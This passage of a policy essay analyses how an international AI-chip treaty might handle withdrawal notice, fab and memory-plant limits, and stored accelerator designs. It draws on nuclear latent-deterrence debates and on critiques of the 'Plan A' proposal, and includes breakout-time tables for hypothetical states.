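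If the treaty allowed monitored production, members would need HBM for lawful accelerators. They could agree to cap the number of memory and packaging lines, but a state that left the treaty would still have the lines the cap allowed.

### Longer withdrawal notice

A longer notice period would give other states more time to respond and would cost industry almost nothing. It would also reduce the advantage of having a reserve, provided the departing state could lawfully design chips during that time but not make them. Let *n* be the length of the notice period, with *D* and *r* again the times to design a new chip and to update a stored one. If the fab is already running, the time a reserve saves after the notice expires is

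saving = max(*D* − *n*, 0) − max(*r* − *n*, 0).

With *D* = 24 months and *r* = 4, a reserve saves 20 months under the four-month notice period that Finke recommends. It saves 12 months under a 12-month notice period, because a state without a reserve can do half its design work before the notice expires, and nothing under a 24-month one. A longer notice period increases the total warning time, but more states could be ready to start production when it ends.

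The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice to withdraw, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, the departing state must send its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment to places the council approves, or permanently disable them. If it complied, its stored designs would be useless until it had rebuilt a fab.

A state that wanted to break out would have little reason to comply. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 with one day's notice instead of three months, arguing that it had already given the rest of the notice in 1993. The MIRI commentary acknowledges that later sanctions didn't stop North Korea's nuclear programme. The draft treaty therefore lets other members take action against a state that has left, including military action as a last resort.

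### Should a treaty control the factory or the file?

A state might leave a treaty with a proven chip layout, open memory plants and a running fab that can make 450,000 accelerators a month. It would then have a million accelerators after about 8 months, including 6 months from tape-out to the first packaged chips. The table shows how much longer this would take if the state had obeyed various treaty limits before leaving. The last column assumes that AI has made chip design much faster.

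| Limit before the state leaves | Delay if a new design takes 24 months | Delay if it takes 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| No stored designs | 24 months | 9 months |
| Memory plants closed | 13 | 13 |
| Memory plants closed and no stored designs | 24 | 13 |
| Fab capacity cut to a tenth | 20 | 20 |
| Fab dismantled | 28 | 28 |
| Fab dismantled and no stored designs | 28 | 28 |

The table supports controlling factories, because the delays this causes stay the same when design gets faster. A ban on designs adds no further delay if the fab is gone, or if the memory plants are closed and a new design takes only 9 months. Inspectors can also confirm that a fab has closed, but not that a state has deleted its designs.

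Current shortages also suggest that factories are the better target. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) finds that chip manufacturing is becoming the tightest limit on how fast AI companies can add computing power. Export controls on factory equipment have had a lasting effect as well. The consultancy Deloitte reports that Chinese companies have adapted older lithography technology in place of the advanced machines they can't buy, but that this is much slower and more expensive. Equipment controls can therefore delay a determined state, though they may not stop it.

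Factory controls are weakest against a state that already has working fabs and is allowed to keep them. Monitoring shows what a fab makes but doesn't reduce what it could make after the state leaves the treaty. A ban on stored designs would cause a long delay if such a state obeyed it, but the state could easily keep a copy because it would have its own process design kits (PDKs), designers and old layouts.

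The treaty could reliably slow this state down only by reducing the state's physical capacity. Cutting back or dismantling advanced fabs would also reduce the supply of phone and computer chips, and the states that own the fabs would resist. In its commentary, MIRI rejects even a complete shutdown of AI chips for now, because it doesn't consider the longer breakout time clearly worth the loss.

Under a production ban, closing memory and packaging lines would be a cheaper compromise than closing the fabs, which could go on making phone chips. The state would have to dismantle the lines or move the machines abroad. If it only switched the lines off and kept the staff, it might restart them in weeks, and most of the 13-month delay would disappear.

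## Would permitted reserves make a treaty more stable or less?

A treaty is stable if its members gain little by leaving and a crisis doesn't make them rush to leave first. Inspectors can't confirm that a state has deleted its chip designs, so negotiators might let every member keep them. This would probably make a treaty more stable between states with similar fabs, because under a ban, a state that had deleted its files would have to worry that a rival had kept a copy. Between states with very different fabs, permission would mainly help the one with better fabs.

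Nobody has tried permitting reserves of chip designs and design tools under a treaty, but nuclear strategists have argued since the 1980s about whether states that give up their bombs should keep the ability to rebuild them.

### Schell's weaponless deterrence

Jonathan Schell, an American writer who campaigned for disarmament, thought a treaty should permit reserves. The New Republic's *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism* summarises the plan in his 1984 book *The Abolition*. The nuclear powers first freeze their arsenals, then agree to abolish them, and finally build defences. They dismantle every warhead but keep the means to make new ones, an arrangement Schell called weaponless deterrence.

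Schell's argument assumes that nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to make a bomb, so a disarmed state that came under attack could rearm and strike back. It also assumes that leaders would foresee this. Schell compared them to chess players who have learned to call off a game four moves before checkmate instead of two, in a passage that the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann quotes in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). If both assumptions hold, governments will keep to the agreement without a world police force, because a breakdown "would be to no one's advantage". And with no warheads ready to launch, a false alarm can't start a nuclear war.

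The British scientist Solly Zuckerman, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books, thought it offered no way to reach an agreement beyond demanding one. A reader replied in a letter to the Review that Zuckerman had ignored the book's main claim, that nuclear weapons can deter without existing. In *The Abolition*, a review in a Canadian peace magazine, McFarlane (1984) objected that the plan still relied on deterrence.

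The argument also holds only if the victim can still rebuild after the first attack and the cheater's head start is too short to decide the outcome. Schell's defences would reduce the advantage of a head start, because they could blunt an attack by a state with only a few bombs.

A state that can restart chip production threatens only to catch up, whereas one that can rebuild its bombs threatens an attacker with destruction. A permitted reserve of chip designs would therefore discourage others from leaving the treaty by reducing what they could gain. This deterrent would fail if a lead of a few months were enough to win.

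### Schelling's objection

The economist Thomas Schelling thought that a world of disarmed states ready to rearm would be more dangerous than one with nuclear weapons (*A world without nuclear weapons?*, 2009). He predicted, in a passage reprinted by First Things (2009), that the United States, Russia, China, Israel and perhaps a dozen other countries would keep hair-trigger plans to rebuild their weapons. They would also target one another's nuclear facilities and practise attacking them. "The urge to preempt would dominate", he wrote, because whoever got the first few bombs could threaten everyone else or destroy their factories.

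Schell and Schelling both assumed that every major power could rearm, but Schell considered what would happen after all of them had rearmed, while Schelling considered the weeks when only one had. Schelling had raised the danger of preventive war between disarmed states as early as 1962. Fuhrmann describes similar worries among other strategists, including Kenneth Waltz, who expected states to rush to arm so that a rival couldn't exploit a brief period of superiority. There is some historical support for these worries. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear plants, whether or not it went on to attack.

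Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, points out that Schelling's argument relies on nuclear weapons seeming so powerful that they would be irresistible in a major crisis. If the first few bombs were less useful, states would have less reason to hurry to build them. The argument is therefore weaker for AI chips, because a state needs so many of them.

Fabs are easier to destroy than nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann says that countries able to enrich uranium usually have many sites. Brazil, for example, has nine sensitive fuel plants and six reactors spread over four states. Centrifuges are also fairly easy to move or hide, and attackers hesitate to bomb a working nuclear plant because that can spread radioactive material. Advanced fabs are few, immobile and full of delicate machines. A single air raid could leave a state unable to make its stockpiled chip designs, however many copies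 it had kept. Its rival wouldn't need any AI chips for the raid, so either side could be tempted to attack first before any chips had been made.

### Fuhrmann's conditions

Some countries have tried to deter others by threatening to build nuclear weapons. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He added that whether it had to do so depended "least of all on Yugoslavia".

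Fuhrmann calls this latent nuclear deterrence and distinguishes three forms of it. A state can threaten to build a bomb, threaten to build one and use it, or let others suspect that it already has one. The threats are weak because carrying them out takes time, costs the state a great deal and may provoke the attack it fears. Fuhrmann argues that they can still work under three conditions:

- Rivals know that the state can make its own fissile material, so the wait would be short and the attacker would have less time to prevent it.
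- The stakes are high enough that rivals believe the state would accept the cost of building a bomb.
- The state shows restraint, so rivals believe it will stay unarmed if they leave it alone. This is essential when the only threat is to build a bomb, since rivals have no reason to hold back if they expect the bomb anyway.

Fuhrmann tests the theory with a database of countries' nuclear capabilities and twenty case studies. The comparison of Argentina and Belgium is especially relevant to stored designs. In the early 1980s the two countries could probably have built a bomb about equally fast, but only Argentina had an active programme to produce fissile material. Other governments worried about Argentina but not about Belgium, which had closed its plutonium plant in 1974.

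Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark are more sceptical, concluding from their own data that latent capacity alone provides few security benefits. Fuhrmann answers that such studies may not be a fair test because they don't separate the states that meet the conditions from those that don't. All the evidence comes from a world in which some countries had nuclear weapons, and Fuhrmann acknowledges that it is nearly impossible to test Schell's idea of a world where none do. A worldwide ban on AI chips would be closer to Schell's world than to the one in the data.

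In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (August 2026), Fuhrmann kept the same three conditions and still considered Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well placed to meet them. All three can make fissile material, and few if any observers suspect them of racing to build a bomb. Iran could make it too, but Israel and the United States struck it in June 2025, hitting even an enrichment plant deep under a mountain. The strikes count against the idea that scattering and burying plants keeps attackers away. They are consistent with the condition about restraint, because the attackers evidently didn't trust Iran to stay unarmed.

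By these standards, an untouched archive of chip designs would deter nobody. Like Belgium's closed plant, it would give other governments little reason to think about what its owner could do. A state that wanted its reserve to discourage others from leaving a treaty would have to declare it and probably keep it up to date, but that upkeep would make other members suspect the state of planning to leave. A treaty could reduce this suspicion by limiting each member's upkeep and letting inspectors watch it. A reserve can't deter anyone while it is secret, and would alarm other members if they discovered it.

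### Davidson's "dry tinder" criticism of Plan A

The debate about AI agreements has focused on finished chips, which a state can use much sooner than designs. Under Plan A, the United States and China hold back improvements in AI software from about 2030 but keep building data centres. Tom Davidson criticised this in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026), comparing the data centres to dry wood piled up in a city that has halted a fire at its gates.

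The fire is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Davidson calculates that the world's AI computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If *g* is the total growth in computing power, then

speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ *g*).

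A collapse of the deal in 2033 would therefore lead to an explosion 25 times as fast as one in 2030, and a collapse in 2040 to one about 600 times as fast. What would have taken a year after a 2030 collapse would take two weeks after one in 2033 and less than a day after one in 2040. The figure for 2040 is very uncertain. Plan A gives a range for growth after 2033, from about 26% a year to a doubling every year, which implies a 2040 speed-up of between about 240 and 1,600 times.

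A commenter on a cross-posted copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that extra chips can't speed up everything. If researchers have to wait a week for an experiment's result, they can't fit a year of such experiments into a day. This is a good reason to doubt that an explosion could take only a day. But even a month would leave governments little time to respond, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks an explosion that fast is possible by 2033.

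Davidson sees two dangers. The deal would become less stable, because a state that feared a rival's secret intelligence explosion might start its own first, much as Schelling feared states would do with bombs. If the deal collapsed, the race would be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had signed it. A state that broke the deal could also immediately start using the many algorithms that companies would have published and regulators had banned.

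### Mutual destruction and cold storage

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. If the deal broke down, each side could shut down or seize the other's data centres, and the owners would probably wreck the chips before the rival could capture them.

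Each country would keep some chips in "cold storage" that the other side couldn't threaten. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* proposes setting the size of these stocks in advance, at a less dangerous level that reflects the balance of power before the deal. In Forethought's figures, the United States would hold 35% of all computing power in 2040, China 20% and everyone else 45%. Their shares of the stored computing power would be 80%, 8% and 12%. The American advantage over China would therefore grow from less than 2:1 to 10:1 if the chips outside storage were destroyed.

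This gives China a reason not to carry out the threat, and Davidson has broader doubts that either country would. Fear of retaliation stops nuclear powers from attacking, but here it would stop the victim from punishing the cheater, since both would lose their data centres. Detecting cheating might also take days, giving the cheater time to copy its AI models to safety. Destroying data centres wouldn't be enough either, because surviving fabs could quickly replace them. Plan A would therefore also put each country's fabs and robot factories where its rival could destroy them. By then these might make up most of the physical economy, and companies would lobby hard to save them.

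Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and fabs and let AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could lift that ban later if they wanted more chips, but would find it much harder to get rid of existing data centres.

Kokotajlo answered these points in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He said the high cost of destruction is intentional, because governments should use it only against something they fear even more, such as a rival about to gain total control. They should handle lesser threats through ordinary diplomacy. He also prefers building chips to improving software because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Extra computing power would let developers use safer methods that are, say, ten times less efficient.

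Kokotajlo concedes, though, that rivals might be too frightened of the economic damage to act, and that a government that called their bluff could go ahead with an intelligence explosion. In that case, Kokotajlo argues, they would at least have judged the danger to be modest after several years of slower progress in which to study it. This depends on governments judging the danger correctly, and Kokotajlo's greatest worry about the plan is that regulators won't. Kokotajlo also calls Davidson's alternative "very reasonable".

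Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, sees one advantage in the scheme. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reproduces comments in which he prefers a mechanism that lets a few powers shut down computing for everyone over one that lets them disable only their enemies.

### Where stored designs would matter

A stored chip design would make no difference during an intelligence explosion that lasted days or weeks, because a fab needs about six months to turn a layout into the first packaged chips. It could matter only in the rebuilding afterwards, and under Plan A it would add little even then.

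If governments destroyed the data centres but spared the fabs, as Davidson fears, the fabs would already have the designs of the chips they had lawfully made. If governments destroyed the fabs too, engineers could usually design a new chip during the rebuilding. Stockpiled files would save much time only if robots could rebuild a fab in a few months while chip design still took years, which seems unlikely.

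Stored designs would matter more under Davidson's alternative. Kokotajlo says its main advantage is time, because if the deal broke down, states would still have to make the extra chips before they could use them. A state with phone-chip fabs and an up-to-date accelerator design could shorten that delay by a year or more.

Designs are safer insurance against a rival's cheating than stored chips because they take longer to use. A government can switch on stored chips within days of a crisis, but it would need months to turn a design into working chips, which would give other governments time to negotiate. The same delay means that designs offer little protection against a rival that already has hidden chips.

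### Equal designs, unequal fabs

Suppose two states, A and B, belong to a treaty that bans making accelerators. Either state would need 24 months to design an accelerator from scratch or 4 months to update a stored design, then 6 months from tape-out to the first packaged chips. Each needs 600,000 chips. A could convert its phone-chip fabs in 3 months, and they would then make 300,000 accelerators a month.

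In the first three rows of the table, B's fabs are identical to A's. In the last three, B has to build a fab, which takes 28 months, and can then make only 100,000 accelerators a month. The breakout times come from the timeline model used earlier.

| B's fabs | Stored designs | A's breakout time (months) | B's breakout time (months) | A's lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A's | Both delete them | 32 | 32 | 0 |
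| Same as A's | Only A keeps them | 12 | 32 | 20 |
| Same as A's | Both keep them | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Not yet built | Both delete them | 32 | 40 | 8 |
| Not yet built | Only A keeps them | 12 | 40 | 28 |
| Not yet built | Both keep them | 12 | 40 | 28 |

With identical fabs, the example supports Schell. If the treaty bans stored designs and B obeys, B could be 20 months behind, and no inspector could rule that out beforehand. Letting both sides keep their designs removes this risk, but it also puts both 12 months from a large stock of chips instead of 32, which leaves less time for diplomacy if the treaty fails.

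Moving first would still give A only a temporary advantage. If A leaves and B follows a month later, A will have 600,000 accelerators when B has 300,000. After a year of production, A will have 3.6 million to B's 3.3 million. Schelling's warning would apply if A could do something decisive with its early lead, or if either state decided to bomb the other's fabs.

If the two states have unequal fabs, keeping designs wouldn't help B reach 600,000 chips any sooner, because its updated design would be ready 24 months before its fab. A would save 20 months. Letting both states keep the same designs would therefore leave B in the same position as if A had cheated on a ban. Leaving the treaty first wouldn't help B, because A could see it building a fab and still finish long before it. B might refuse to sign, look for an ally with fabs, or plan to attack A's fabs in a crisis.

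A could offer B a stock of finished chips as compensation, but the stock would have to be very large, because A could have made 7.2 million accelerators by the time B made its first, in month 34. That is more than a third of the frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, and B could use them on the first day of a crisis, so A would be unlikely to agree. Plan A's cold storage instead gives the largest stock to the country that was ahead before the deal. One commentator Zvi cites thinks China might accept equality with the United States in AI but not a deal that enshrined American superiority.

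Real negotiations would also involve more than two states. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and bargaining power. The United States and China both depend on some of these countries for parts of the chip supply chain, so a government's breakout time could depend on which of them sided with it.

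Limits on A's factories would reduce its lead over B. If A had to close its memory plants and needed 18 months to restart them, as in the earlier example, its breakout time with a stored design would rise from 12 months to 21, and its lead would fall from 28 months to 19. If A had to dismantle its fabs and spend 28 months rebuilding them, its breakout time would be 36 months and its lead 4 months.
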